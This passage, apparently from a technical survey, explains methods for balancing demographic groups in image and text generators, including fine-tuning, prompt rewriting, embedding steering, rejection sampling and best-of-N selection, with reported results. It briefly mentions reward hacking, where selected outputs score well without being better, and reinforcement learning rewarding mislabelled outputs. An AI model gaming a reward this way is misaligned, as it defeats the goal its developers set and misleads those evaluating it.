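Shen and colleagues applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5, training a small set of added weights in the text encoder on 1,000 occupations and testing on 50 others. Their bias score is the average difference in frequency between pairs of groups. Correcting gender and race together lowered the gender score from 0.67 to 0.16, which is roughly the change from an 84/16 split to a 58/42 split. The race score, over four broad groups, fell from 0.42 to 0.09, and its worst possible value is 0.50. With 60 to 160 images per occupation, a perfectly balanced model would still have a gender score of 0.06 to 0.10 by chance.

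Correcting one attribute could make another worse. When the target covered race alone, the gender score worsened from 0.67 to 0.74. When it covered gender and race, the share of older people fell from 20% to 15%. Adding a target of 25% older people brought their average share to 24.8% and preserved the gains on gender and race. The researchers set the age target within each combination of gender and race, since otherwise the model could have met it with young White women and old Black men.

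The correction carried over only partly to other wordings. All the training prompts followed the template "a photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person". On 40 occupational captions from the web, the race score fell from 0.39 to 0.30. When prompted for a painting of a woman, the corrected model still drew women, and more of them were Asian than before, but no more were Black or Indian.

The choice of which weights to train affected image quality more than balance. Training five artificial tokens at the start of the prompt gave a gender score of 0.24, compared with 0.23 for training the text encoder and 0.17 for training both the text encoder and the denoising network. But training the denoising network damaged skin texture and produced some faces that the classifier labelled as one gender and a human viewer saw as the other. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend changing only the parts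 that process language.

Even then there were side effects. Images matched their prompts as well as before by an automatic measure, but on 19 prompts from real users the lead author noticed some unnatural faces, noisier cartoons and a poorer likeness of Snoop Dogg. This was one person's impression of a few images. Training took about 48 hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors, or about 56 with the age target.

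Later work has looked for methods that pursue the same goal with less computation or apply more generally. LightFair (Han and colleagues, 2025) also adjusts the text encoder. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) compares LightFair with Shen's method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using six professions and a score that is zero when the groups are even. Shen's method reduced the gender score from the base model's 0.73 to 0.38, while LightFair reduced it to 0.30 and produced images that matched their prompts better. The race score fell from 0.54 to 0.20 with Shen's method and 0.18 with LightFair. Khalafi and colleagues (2026) fine-tune diffusion models with an algorithm closely related to the relax loss.

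### The relax loss on animal pictures

Smith and colleagues tested their two losses on an image generator, using animals instead of people. The model, TarFlow, is a normalizing flow, which turns noise into an image through a reversible function. Because the function is reversible, the exact probability of any image can be calculated, which the losses require. When they asked TarFlow for "wildlife", about 36% of the pictures showed lions, and fewer than 7% showed foxes or wolves. They aimed for an equal share of each of six animals and used an OpenAI model to identify the animal in each picture.

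The relax loss reduced the total variation distance between the generated shares and equal shares from 0.306 to 0.101, which means that about 10 pictures in 100 would still have had to show a different animal, down from 31. However, the pictures became less like real images as measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are closer. FID rose from 15.9 to 21.0, even though the researchers had balanced the real images they compared with the corrected model's output. About 8% of the corrected model's pictures showed animals outside the wildlife class, and some blended several animals. If the distance of 0.101 counts those 8% as errors, they account for most of it, and the six intended animals had nearly equal shares of the remaining pictures.

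The reward loss, which directly targets the tilted distribution, left the model almost unchanged and didn't reduce the imbalance. Smith and colleagues did not compare their losses with Shen's method, because that method needs a classifier that outputs probabilities and their classifier gave only a name. The experiment gives no direct evidence about people, and six visually distinct animals are an easier case than the race or gender of a face.

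### Writing the group into the prompt

The simplest correction leaves the model unchanged. A program draws a group at random from the target distribution and adds it to the prompt, so that "a photo of a nurse" becomes "a photo of a male nurse" half of the time. Fair Diffusion, which Friedrich and colleagues published in 2023, similarly adds a random cue such as "male" or "female" when it recognizes an occupation in the prompt. It doesn't work for occupations missing from its list, as Shen and colleagues point out.

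Fu and colleagues tested FairImagen on Stable Diffusion 3 with 100 professions and 12 images for each, and included prompt rewriting as a baseline. Their version of prompt rewriting splits the images evenly between the groups instead of drawing a group at random. The table gives the Fairness Score, where 1 means equal shares, for corrections of one attribute at a time. The other two columns cover only the gender correction. Prompt match measures how well the image agrees with the text, and image quality is scored by a model trained on human ratings.

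| Method | Gender | Race | Age | Prompt match | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.167 | 0.193 | 0.165 | 0.785 | 0.574 |
| "Please avoid gender bias" or similar | 0.292 | 0.266 | 0.202 | 0.755 | 0.601 |
| Group written into the prompt | 0.732 | 0.444 | 0.210 | 0.766 | 0.586 |
| FairImagen | 0.560 | 0.389 | 0.412 | 0.771 | 0.541 |

Naming the group worked best for gender and race, and it slightly improved image quality. A general request to avoid bias had little effect, probably because an image generator, like a language model, produces each output separately.

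Even when the prompts named the group, the results were well short of a perfect score. A gender score of 0.732 corresponds to a 63/37 split, although exactly half of the prompts specified each gender. So either the model's images failed to reflect some of the added words or the classifier mislabeled some faces. Adding words for age had almost no measurable effect.

Fu and colleagues treat prompt rewriting as an upper bound rather than a competitor because, they argue, a person has to design each prompt. That seems too harsh for requests about a single person, where a short program can insert the demographic term. Harder prompts need more judgement. The program has to recognize that "a male nurse" or "my grandmother" already specifies a gender, and it should leave prompts about historical figures unchanged to avoid producing historically false images. Sakurai and Sato (2025) instead use a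 language model to detect prompts likely to produce biased images and rewrite them.

Rewriting the prompt can also bring out portrayal bias, because it now names a demographic group. Alvero and colleagues measured the attractiveness gap with prompts of this type.

### Removing demographic directions from the embedding

FairImagen corrects for bias after the text encoder has processed the prompt. It assumes that information about a demographic group lies along certain directions in the embedding space, so that moving an embedding one way makes the generated person more likely to be a man, and moving it the other way makes the person more likely to be a woman.

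To find those directions, Fu and colleagues collect a small set of prompts that name a group, such as "a lady playing computer", and compute their embeddings. They then look for a projection P, a matrix that keeps only some of the directions in the space, by solving

minimize −Tr(PᵀΣP) + λ‖BP‖², subject to PᵀP = I.

The first term rewards keeping the variation between prompts, which Σ describes. The second penalizes keeping the directions that separate the groups, given by the rows of B. At generation time, the program replaces a new prompt's embedding e with PPᵀe, which drops those directions.

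Removing gender from the embedding doesn't balance the images, because the model still has to draw someone and falls back on its usual choice. FairImagen therefore adds a random shift along a group direction:

e″ = PPᵀe + ε · δ · ν_g

Here ν_g points from the average embedding towards group g, δ is a shift of a size found among real prompts for that group, and ε sets the overall strength. The projection with noise in no particular direction scored 0.167 for gender fairness, compared with 0.136 without the projection. Replacing that noise with shifts along the group directions raised the score to 0.455, so nearly all of the gain came from pushing embeddings towards a group, and little from removing the information. The shifts also restored some variety. The method generated a clean-shaven and oddly neutral firefighter without them, and a bearded one with them.

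Stronger correction, by keeping fewer directions or adding more noise, improved balance but weakened image quality and the match with the prompt. Correcting race and gender together worked best when the program treated each combination, such as Asian women, as a separate group. In a separate comparison of methods, that version scored 0.429 for gender, while removing race and gender one after the other scored only 0.106. The results in the table above also come from very small samples. If Fu and colleagues scored each profession separately, as their set-up suggests, a perfectly balanced random generator would average only about 0.77 on 12 images, so FairImagen's 0.560 is somewhat better than it looks.

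Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results in *EquiSteer* when they ran the published FairImagen code on the image model SDXL. With all the professions pooled, the share of each gender was only 0.098 away from one half, but the average gap within each profession was 0.372, which corresponds to an 87/13 split. FairImagen had balanced the total while most professions kept a strong skew. Fu's own score of 0.560 corresponds to an average gap of 0.22 on a different model, so the method's performance may also depend heavily on the generator or the settings.

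### Steering the cross-attention layers

EquiSteer adjusts the outputs of the cross-attention layers in the denoising network. Gaintseva and colleagues first run the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the demographic group, such as "a man on a beach" and "a woman on a beach", using 126 pairs for gender. They then compute a steering vector for each group, layer and denoising step from the differences in the layers' outputs. Adding the vector for women to a layer's output makes a woman more likely to appear.

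At generation time the method works as follows:

1. At the first denoising step, the program measures how strongly one layer's output points along each steering vector. If the signal for any group exceeds a threshold, the prompt probably names a group already, and the model generates the image without any correction. The threshold lies halfway between the average signals for neutral prompts and for prompts that name the group.
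2. For a neutral prompt, the program draws a group at random, with equal chances.
3. At every layer and step, it removes the part of the output that lies along any of the group directions, and then adds the vector for the chosen group.

If c is a layer's output, the columns of U span the group directions and s is the chosen group's vector, the new output is

c_new = (I − UUᵀ)c + α·s.

The strength α equals the average signal at that layer when a prompt names the group. The program then rescales the output to its original length.

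Adding the vector alone left an average gender gap of 0.165 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Removing the old signal before adding the vector reduced the gap to 0.095, but at most about 73% of images then showed a man when the prompt specified one. With the check at the first step, the gap fell to 0.051 and the images matched nearly every request for a man or a woman.

The main test used 1,000 images for each of eight professions, so sampling error is small. The table shows the less common gender's share of images on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the target is 50%. The last row shows CMMD, a measure of distance from real photographs (lower is better).

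| | Base model | Fair Diffusion | Shen's fine-tuning | EquiSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, CEO | 3% | 45% | 19% | 48% |
| Women, doctor | 8% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Women, pilot | 15% | 74% | 26% | 42% |
| Women, technician | 1% | 55% | 17% | 38% |
| Men, fashion designer | 8% | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| Men, librarian | 19% | 30% | 54% | 47% |
| Men, teacher | 22% | 21% | 23% | 42% |
| Men, nurse | 1% | 16% | 21% | 43% |
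| Average gap from one half | 0.403 | 0.167 | 0.264 | 0.051 |
| CMMD | 0.532 | 0.586 | 0.783 | 0.519 |

Fair Diffusion worked much better for jobs that the base model depicted as male, and it made women a large majority of pilots. Shen's fine-tuning did worse here than in Shen's own tests, perhaps because the prompts here were worded like "A photo of a nurse", while the training prompts were worded like "the face of a nurse, a person".

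On newer models, EquiSteer reduced the average gender gap from 0.381 to 0.075 for SDXL and from 0.473 to 0.097 for SANA. It also reduced the race gaps by about three quarters and could correct gender, race, age and body type in the same image. Body type was the hardest to correct. Its gap on SDXL fell only from 0.317 to 0.220 when it was corrected alone. Measurement error may partly explain why this improvement was so small, since labels from GPT-4o, which agreed well with human raters, showed a larger one.

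The results on these eight professions may overstate how well EquiSteer works. On the larger set of professions from the FairImagen tests, its average gap on SDXL was 0.173, which is less than half of FairImagen's 0.372 but more than twice EquiSteer's gap on the eight professions. If the retest used 12 images per profession, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.11.

Image quality hardly changed on any of the four models tested. On SANA, for example, CMMD went from 0.890 to 0.905. Gaintseva and colleagues measured this on 30,000 captions from a general photo collection. Many such captions mention no people or already specify a man or a woman, so the first step should switch the correction off for them. The scores are therefore good evidence that EquiSteer does little harm to ordinary requests, but weaker evidence about the quality of the images it changes.

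Scenes with several people are harder to correct. The check applies to the whole image, so a prompt for "a male doctor and a nurse" may switch off the correction for the nurse as well. On prompts with more than one subject or a more complex scene, the gap on SANA fell by only 48%, from 0.295 to 0.155.

### Optimizing the embedding while the image forms

Text Embedding Steering (TES), the method that Kim and colleagues propose, also acts during denoising, but it changes the prompt's embedding and adapts the change to each image. It relies on the fact that the program can estimate the finished picture long before it is finished. Rearranging the formula for noisy images gives

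x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε_t) / √a_t,

where ε_t is the network's current noise prediction. Early on this estimate is blurred, but it soon shows the outline of a person.

TES first makes a quick preview of every image in a set, using fewer denoising steps. CLIP, a model that measures how well images and texts match, scores each preview against descriptions such as "a male person" and "a female person". TES then ranks the previews by these scores and assigns the female label to the half that look most like women and the male label to the rest. Shen's method assigns target labels in much the same way, but TES does so during generation.

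The full generation then begins with a small update to the embedding. Between 10% and 50% of the way through denoising, the program repeatedly estimates the finished picture, scores it with CLIP and adjusts the embedding to lower the loss

L = −λ₁ log[ exp(s_target/τ) / (exp(s_target/τ) + exp(s_other/τ)) ] + λ₂(1 − s_prompt) + γ‖Δe‖².

The values s are CLIP's scores for the assigned gender, the other gender and the original prompt. The parameter τ sets how sharply the first term responds to differences, and Δe is the change to the embedding. The first term makes the person look more like the assigned gender, the second keeps the profession recognizable and the third keeps the change small.

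Timing matters because the image's overall structure forms early, and later changes mostly affect details. The initial update alone lowered the imbalance score only from 0.82 to 0.81. The repeated updates alone lowered it to 0.29, and both together lowered it to 0.25.

Kim and colleagues tested TES on Stable Diffusion 2.1, generating 100 images for each of six professions and repeating the test five times. The imbalance score for gender fell from 0.85 to 0.26, and the score for race, which used three groups, fell from 0.63 to 0.15. On version 1.5, the gender score fell from 0.73 to 0.09, the lowest of the 16 methods compared. Agreement with the prompt changed little on version 2.1. On version 1.5, TES lowered it from 29.3 to 28.7, while LightFair raised it to 30.6.

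TES also improved FID from 259 to 226 in the gender test, but this doesn't show that the images became more realistic. The real images used for comparison came from FairFace, a dataset balanced by race, gender and age, so more varied faces would lower the score even without any gain in realism.

The largest drawback is slower generation. On one Nvidia RTX 4090, an image took 37.3 seconds instead of 3.2, and peak memory use rose from 3.6 to 9.9 gigabytes. A company that generates millions of images would probably find this impractical, whereas fine-tuning requires a lot of computation once and adds almost none to each image afterwards.

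### Whole batches and single requests

A single image can't be demographically balanced, so a method that handles one request at a time must randomize the group, with probabilities that produce the target shares across many users. Prompt rewriting and EquiSteer do this explicitly by sampling a group for each image. FairImagen does it more loosely, through random shifts that may or may not change the group. A fine-tuned model needs batches only during training, and afterwards the starting noise determines which group appears.

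TES as published needs a set of images, because it assigns groups by ranking the previews. The optimization itself would work on one image, so a service could instead choose each image's group at random. However, it would then sometimes have to turn an image that was clearly going to show a man into one of a woman, which ranking mostly avoids. Balancing Act, a method Parihar and colleagues published in 2024, needs a batch for the steering itself, because it predicts the group shares across the batch while the images are still forming and steers all of them together towards the target.

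When a user asks for several pictures at once, choosing the gender in each one independently can produce an unbalanced set. With an even gender target, four images will all show the same gender one time in eight, and the user may reasonably take that for bias. A service that handles the four as one request can assign two women and two men, in random order. Prompt rewriting and EquiSteer both allow this, since the program chooses the group before it makes the image.

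## Rejection sampling and best-of-N selection

Rejection sampling corrects each demographic group's share of the outputs after generation. A program keeps or discards each output at random, with a probability that depends only on the output's group.

### The acceptance rule

Zameshina, Teytaud and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Generative Modeling*, give the rule for any number of groups:

1. Divide each group's target share tᵢ by its share sᵢ in the base model, and let M be the largest of these ratios.
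2. Generate an output and label its group i.
3. Keep the output with probability tᵢ / (M·sᵢ). Otherwise discard it and return to step 2.

In the lawyer example, the ratios are again 2.78 for women and 0.61 for men, so M is 2.78. The program keeps every story about a woman and 0.61/2.78 = 22% of the stories about men. Out of 100 stories, it keeps 18 about women and about 18 about men. This is 36% of the total, so each accepted story requires an average of 2.8 generations.

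A particular output y from group i is generated and accepted with probability p(y)·tᵢ / (M·sᵢ). The probabilities p(y) in group i sum to sᵢ, so the next output belongs to group i and is accepted with probability tᵢ/M. The target shares sum to one, so the next output is accepted with probability 1/M, whatever its group. Group i's share of accepted outputs is therefore (tᵢ/M) / (1/M) = tᵢ, the target share, and each accepted output takes M generations on average.

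An accepted output y in group i has probability p(y)·tᵢ/sᵢ, so the relative probabilities within each group don't change. This is the same tilted distribution as before, obtained without any training.

The method preserves quality because it leaves the base model's stories unaltered. For the same reason, it can't correct portrayal bias unless the portrayal is part of the label. Suppose 20% of the female lawyers and 80% of the male ones were brave. Stories about brave women would then make up 3.6% of the total, and equal shares for the four combinations of gender and bravery would require 0.25/0.036 = 6.9 generations per accepted story.

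Changing how often a group appears in the output also changes how often features correlated with that group appear. When *Generative Visual Prompt* (2022) balanced race in a generator trained on MetFaces, a collection of faces from artworks, the output contained more sculptures, probably because almost all the paintings and sketches in the collection show White people.

### Rare and missing groups

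If a group's base share is 0.1% and the target is 50%, M is 500. Out of 1,000 outputs, the program keeps the one that shows the group and, on average, one of the other 999. Each request therefore takes 500 generations on average, but one in twenty would take about 1,500 or more. In the lawyer example, fewer than one request in twenty would take more than seven.

This correction has a KL divergence of 2.76 nats, about ten times that of the lawyer correction, but it requires 180 times as many generations.

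The method fails when a group's base share is zero, because the model never produces an output from that group. A share of zero can be hard to distinguish from a very small one. Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, asked the image model HiDream-O1-Image for 1,000 portraits of a person working in medicine. They sorted the portraits into 16 combinations of gender, age and race, and only three appeared, all of them young women. The other 13 combinations together could still have a true share of up to about 0.3%. A target of equal shares would give them 81% of the output, so even if their true share were that high, the program would have to generate about 270 images for each one it kept.

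### Wrong or unknown base shares

The acceptance rule needs the base shares, which a customer of a closed service has to estimate. A sample of 100 lawyer stories gives a confidence interval of 10% to 26% for the base share of women, so the lawyer rule could produce anywhere from 34% to 62% women.

Base shares also differ between prompts, so each type of prompt needs its own estimate. If the program applied the lawyer rule to stories about nurses, and 90% of the nurses were already women, it would discard most of the male nurses and raise the women's share to 98%.

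Jiang, Austern and colleagues avoid estimating the shares. Their program first draws a group at random from the target distribution, then generates until an output from that group appears. For the lawyers, where the draw is equally likely to select a woman or a man, this takes an average of 5.6 generations for a woman and 1.2 for a man, or 3.4 overall. Not knowing the base shares adds about 0.6 of a generation per story. They prove that, for a single output, no method that lacks the base shares can meet the target exactly for every model with fewer generations on average.

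The overhead is proportionally higher when there is little bias to correct. A model that already wrote equal numbers of men and women would need two generations per story on average, because the first story would show the wrong group half of the time. Larger batches reduce this overhead, because the program draws the whole list of groups in advance and generates until it can fill every place. As the batch grows, the number of generations per lawyer story falls back towards 2.8.

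The random draw should come from ordinary code, not the model. When told to pick one of the 16 combinations at random, HiDream produced only five of them in 1,000 images. Language models have a similar weakness. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-70B to output 0 or 1 with a stated probability. Over 101 probabilities and four wordings, its actual frequency was off by 20 percentage points on average. When they instead gave it a proposed value and told it to act as a rejection sampler, the average error fell to 6 points. A perfect random generator would average about 3 points on samples of that size, so ordinary code would still be more accurate.

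### The cost of filtering current models

A service may not need to meet the target exactly. Jiang, Austern and colleagues also let the program stop at a preset number of generations. If the batch can't fill the list of groups the program drew, the program draws another list from those the batch can fill. In a simulation with eight groups, an exact match would have taken at least 4.7 generations per output. Stopping at about two generations per output reduced the KL divergence from the target to less than 0.05 nats per output, down from 0.19.

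They then tested filtering on real models, returning 50 outputs at a time and using GPT-5.5 to label the images. The table shows how much sampling it took to match equal shares exactly or nearly exactly.

| Task | Prompt | Outputs that matched their prompt | Generations per returned output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, 16 groups (HiDream) | Names the group | 97% | 3.1 |
| Photos of three people, 8 compositions (HiDream) | Names the composition | 22% | 11.9 |
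| Patient profiles, 4 levels of local deprivation (GPT-5.5) | Names the level | 36% | 21.4 |
| Patient profiles, 4 levels of local deprivation (GPT-5.5) | Names a random county | Not applicable | 1.7 |

For the portraits, naming the group in the prompt accounted for most of the improvement, since all 16 combinations now appeared. The random list has only 50 places for 16 groups, so it often includes six or seven people from one group. By a rough calculation, even a perfectly balanced generator would need nearly three images per place, so many of the extra images still needed have little to do with bias.

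Only 22% of the group photos had the composition requested in the prompt, but 62% had one of the eight compositions the researchers wanted. Filtering could therefore keep many images that didn't match their prompts.

The patient profiles show how much the base distribution matters. Each profile's deprivation level came from a US government index of social vulnerability by ZIP code. Telling GPT-5.5 which level to aim for produced very uneven shares of profiles across the levels. Giving it a random county, with no mention of deprivation, spread the profiles more evenly and made filtering twelve times more efficient. Balancing the levels again changed another attribute. With the prompts that named a level, filtering reduced the share of profiles from areas with high housing costs from 60% to between 35% and 41%.

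Fixing the exact number of images from each group suits a request for four pictures, but it can distort a synthetic dataset. Jiang, Austern and colleagues used sets of 50 HiDream portraits to estimate how often face-recognition software mistakes two different people for the same person. Most of these errors involved two people from the same group. The error rate would be 6.4% if portraits were drawn at random with each group equally likely. Choosing nearly equal numbers from each group gave an estimate of 4.7%, because it left fewer same-group pairs. The capped method gave 6.1%.

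### Rejecting before the output is finished

Rejection sampling wastes less computation if the program can label outputs before finishing them. If the first tenth of a lawyer story settles the character's gender, the program could apply the acceptance rule at that point and abandon the rejected stories. On average it would start 2.8 stories and abandon 1.8 of them, so each finished story would take about 1.2 times as much computation as an unfiltered one. The accepted stories would still have the correct distribution, because finishing a story would not change its label. Text Embedding Steering, the image method from the previous section, already labels a quick preview of each picture, and a rejection filter could use such previews too.

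A single-pass image generator allows rejection even earlier, before generating an image. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a list of random numbers, its latent vector, directly into a picture. Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2021), in *Latent reweighting, an almost free improvement for GANs*, trained a small network to give each latent vector z a weight w(z), capped at m. The program keeps each vector with probability w(z)/m and runs the generator only on those it keeps. This matched earlier rejection methods with about a fifteenth of the computation. Their aim was to avoid poor images, but the method could also balance groups if the weights reflected group shares.

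In *Debiasing Pretrained Generative Models by Uniformly Sampling Semantic Attributes*, Gerych, Hickey and colleagues (2023) trained a module that produces latent vectors from which an unchanged generator makes equal numbers of samples from each group, so no samples need to be discarded. In a text-to-image model, the group depends on the prompt as well as the noise, so a similar module would have to take the prompt into account.

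### Weighting the training data

Earlier work applied the same ratios to the data a model learns from. Choi, Grover and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, assumed that a developer has a large biased dataset and a small reference dataset with the desired shares, neither of which has group labels. They trained a classifier to guess which dataset an image came from. If c(x) is the probability it gives to the reference set, the weight of an image from the biased set is

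w(x) = γ · c(x) / (1 − c(x)),

where γ is the ratio of biased to reference images in the classifier's training. The generator then trains on both datasets, with each biased image's loss multiplied by its weight. If women made up 18% of the biased set and 50% of the reference set, and the datasets differed in no other way, an ideal classifier would give the same ratios as the acceptance rule, but nothing gets discarded.

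The method depends on the two datasets differing only in group shares. If the reference photographs also had better lighting, the classifier would detect that difference too, and well-lit images would gain weight regardless of who was in them. In tests on celebrity faces, the weights reduced bias by 49% relative to the baselines when 90% of the biased set belonged to one group, and by 24% when 80% did. Few organisations can use this approach on a current model, because it requires training the generator from scratch.

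### Combining rejection with fine-tuning

A developer can avoid generating and discarding extra outputs at every request by fine-tuning the model on the accepted ones. Collecting 10,000 accepted stories about lawyers would take about 28,000 generations. Filtering uses 1.8 extra generations per request, so fine-tuning would save that many generations after about 16,000 requests, not counting the computation used for training.

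However, the fine-tuned model only approximates the filtered distribution. In tests by Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning balanced short answers but hardly improved longer stories. Discarding samples may also be wasteful. In *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026), a study of general image quality, researchers kept the 57% of 357,300 samples that passed a quality threshold. Fine-tuning on those did worse on every benchmark, including one for diversity, than training that weighted samples by their score.

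Fine-tuning a model first and applying rejection sampling afterwards works well for rare groups. In *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) returned to the hardest target from Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, in which every biography is about a scientist and half are about women. Female scientists made up 0.14% of the base model's biographies, so filtering its output would take about 360 generations per accepted text. They made up 19.6% of the biographies from Khalifa and colleagues' fine-tuned model, so filtering that model's output by group would take only about 2.6 generations per accepted text.

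Eikema and colleagues wanted more than the right shares. Fine-tuning had also changed which biographies the model wrote within each group, and they wanted to undo that. Their method, quasi-rejection sampling, accepts a text x with probability

min(1, P(x) / (c·q(x))),

where P(x) is the tilted weight before rescaling, q(x) is the text's probability under the fine-tuned model, and c is a number the user chooses. Exact rejection sampling needs a c so large that the ratio never exceeds one, and for language models such a number may be unknown or infinite. With a smaller c, the program accepts more texts but gives too little weight to those whose ratio is above one. The total variation distance from the target is at most the probability that the target distribution gives to those texts, which the program can estimate.

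When the program kept one text in ten, 44.8% of the biographies were about women and 99.7% were about scientists, but the total variation distance was still 0.27. Keeping one in a thousand raised the women's share to 49.5%. Most of the sampling was therefore used to restore the base model's writing within each group, and a developer who cares mainly about the shares could avoid it. The method also needs the probability of each text, which many commercial services don't provide.

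### Best-of-N selection

Rejection sampling can also use a score in place of a group label. If output y has score r(y) and the highest possible score is r_max, a program can accept y with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β). *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) shows that the accepted outputs then follow the distribution that human-feedback training with a KL penalty of strength β is meant to produce. But when β is small, the program rejects almost every output, because one that scores 5β below the maximum has only a 0.7% chance of being accepted.

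Many developers therefore use best-of-N selection, which always generates N outputs and returns the one with the highest score. If no two outputs have the same score, the KL divergence from the base model is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 1.20 nats for N = 8.

This procedure does not use a target share. The table gives the percentage of returned lawyer stories that would be about women if the base model's share were 18%.

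| How the score treats gender | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to gender | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Every woman's story scores above every man's | 18% | 55% | 80% | 96% |
| Every man's story scores above every woman's | 18% | 0.1% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

Scoring each story for bias doesn't correct a gender imbalance, because a single story about a male lawyer isn't biased. If the scorer accepts such stories, the imbalance remains. If it gives them lower scores for being stereotypical, the program picks a story about a woman whenever one is available, so with enough candidates nearly every lawyer is a woman. Some value of N might make 50% of the lawyers women, but that value would differ for every prompt.

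Selection for quality can make an imbalance much worse. Zameshina and colleagues report that the face generator StyleGAN2 produced 4.64% Black faces and 71.55% White ones. When the program EvolGAN searched 40 candidates for the one with the best technical quality score, the shares became 0% and 81.25%. They found that quality scores tended to be higher for the most common group, perhaps because the generator draws that group best. Scores trained on human ratings can be similarly biased. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that all five image reward models it tested consistently favoured certain groups.

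To control each group's share of the images, a program has to select a whole set at once. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this for object colours, which can change when a faster image generator replaces a slower one. It removed images below a quality threshold and then chose 32 of up to 128 candidates so that the mix of colours matched the slower model's as closely as possible. This reduced the colour shift, as judged by people, by 10% to 35% on three generators. A demographic version would have to check that the quality threshold didn't remove images of one group more often than images of another.

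### Selecting less biased text

Best-of-N selection is better suited to portrayal bias, where each output can be good or bad on its own. *BiasFilter* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this selection repeatedly within an answer. Every 128 tokens, it compares up to eight candidate continuations and extends the four that a reward model rates as fairest. A 512-token answer can therefore require generating about 4,096 tokens, plus the scoring.

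They trained the reward model on 4,195 pairs of more and less stereotyped responses, which GPT-4 had scored and people had checked. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct when it continued texts about particular groups. GPT-4 gave the bias scores, where lower is better. A separate classifier gave the regard scores, which measure how favourably a text describes a group, and higher is better.

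| | Age | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias score, base model | 18.0 | 15.8 | 18.3 | 14.0 |
| Bias score, BiasFilter | 10.8 | 9.3 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Regard, base model | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Regard, BiasFilter | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The bias scores fell by about a third or more, but GPT-4 also helped to choose the reward model's training data, so the scores partly measure how well the filter learned GPT-4's preferences. Measured by the separate classifier, the gains were smaller for age, gender and religion, and results for race were slightly worse. The improvement was also smaller in conversations, where the bias score for age fell only from 19.4 to 19.1.

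BiasFilter also works on closed models, since it needs only the text they generate. It lowered GPT-4o's gender bias score from 10.4 to 6.7. It preserved fluency and variety of wording on most of the models tested.

Best-of-N selection is vulnerable to reward hacking, in which outputs score well without being better. In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara and Uchibe (2025) explain that a reward model is an imperfect substitute for the real goal, so selecting too hard for its score can lead to worse outputs. They study versions that add a regularization term to the score to limit reward hacking.

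*Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (Raheem, 2026) selects among candidates one word at a time. A second language model acts as a judge and rates each candidate word for fairness and fluency. Raheem compared this method with two alternatives on 200 English and Urdu prompts and four models. In one, the judge explains what is wrong with a word and the generator revises it. In the other, the generator checks its own words against a list of fairness rules. Revision after a critique worked best, raising the average fairness rating by up to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same judge guided the revisions and gave these ratings, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated.

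The amount of computation depends on how the candidates are obtained. A developer with access to the model can read the N most likely words from a single pass, so best-of-N adds no work for the generator. The judge must still rate every candidate, which means 100 ratings for a 20-word passage with five candidates per word. A customer who can see only the generated text must also call the generator N times per word.

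Most words can't express a stereotype, so Raheem added a quick check in which the generator judges whether a word might be biased. The full procedure starts only if the answer is yes. If the generator flags a fraction φ of words and the full procedure takes k extra passes, the generator makes 2 + φk passes per word. GPT-4o-mini flagged 13% of words, which kept its computation near twice the normal amount. Gemma 3, a much smaller model, flagged 95%, so the check saved almost no computation.

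A service could combine the two methods to get both the right shares and better portrayals. It would draw the group first, generate until it had several candidates from that group, and return the one with the best score. Because the candidates would all come from the same group, choosing among them couldn't change the shares. For the lawyers, choosing from four candidates would take about 14 generations per story.

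## What happens when the classifier misjudges a group

Calibration and rejection sampling both balance the labels that an attribute classifier assigns. If the classifier makes mistakes, a set of outputs with perfectly balanced labels can still contain far more people from one group than from another.

### Balanced labels, unbalanced people

Suppose an image generator shows women in 18% of its pictures of lawyers. The classifier labels 10% of the men as women and 2% of the women as men, so it is right about 91% of the time. For 1,000 pictures, the labels come out like this:

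| | Labelled "woman" | Labelled "man" |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of women | 176 | 4 |
| Pictures of men | 82 | 738 |
| Total | 258 | 742 |
| True share of women | 68% | 0.5% |

To reach equal shares, a rejection filter keeps all 258 pictures labelled "woman" and a random 258 of those labelled "man". The labels now split 50/50, but only 68% of the pictures labelled "woman" show women, and almost all of those labelled "man" show men. The true share of women is therefore about 34%.

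For the general case, let s be the true share of women in the base model's output, a the probability that the classifier labels a woman as a woman, and b the probability that it labels a man as a woman. The classifier reports a share of

ŝ = s·a + (1 − s)·b,

which is 25.8% here. If a developer then balances the labels to a target t, the true share becomes

t · s·a/ŝ + (1 − t) · s(1 − a)/(1 − ŝ).

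The first fraction is the share of women among outputs the classifier labels "woman", and the second is the share of women among outputs it labels "man". The formula also applies to calibration, because both methods have the same tilted target distribution.

The error rate for men matters more than the error rate for women, because there are more than four times as many men. If the classifier instead mislabelled 10% of the women and 2% of the men, the true share of women after balancing would be about 46%.

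Running the same classifier on the kept pictures can't reveal the problem. It would classify exactly 50% of them as women, and a larger sample would only make that wrong figure look more certain. The evaluation of Fair-GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Chen and colleagues propose, has this weakness because the same classifiers supply the training reward and score the result. Reinforcement learning can also make the errors more common, since it rewards any output that gets the desired label, whether or not that label is correct.

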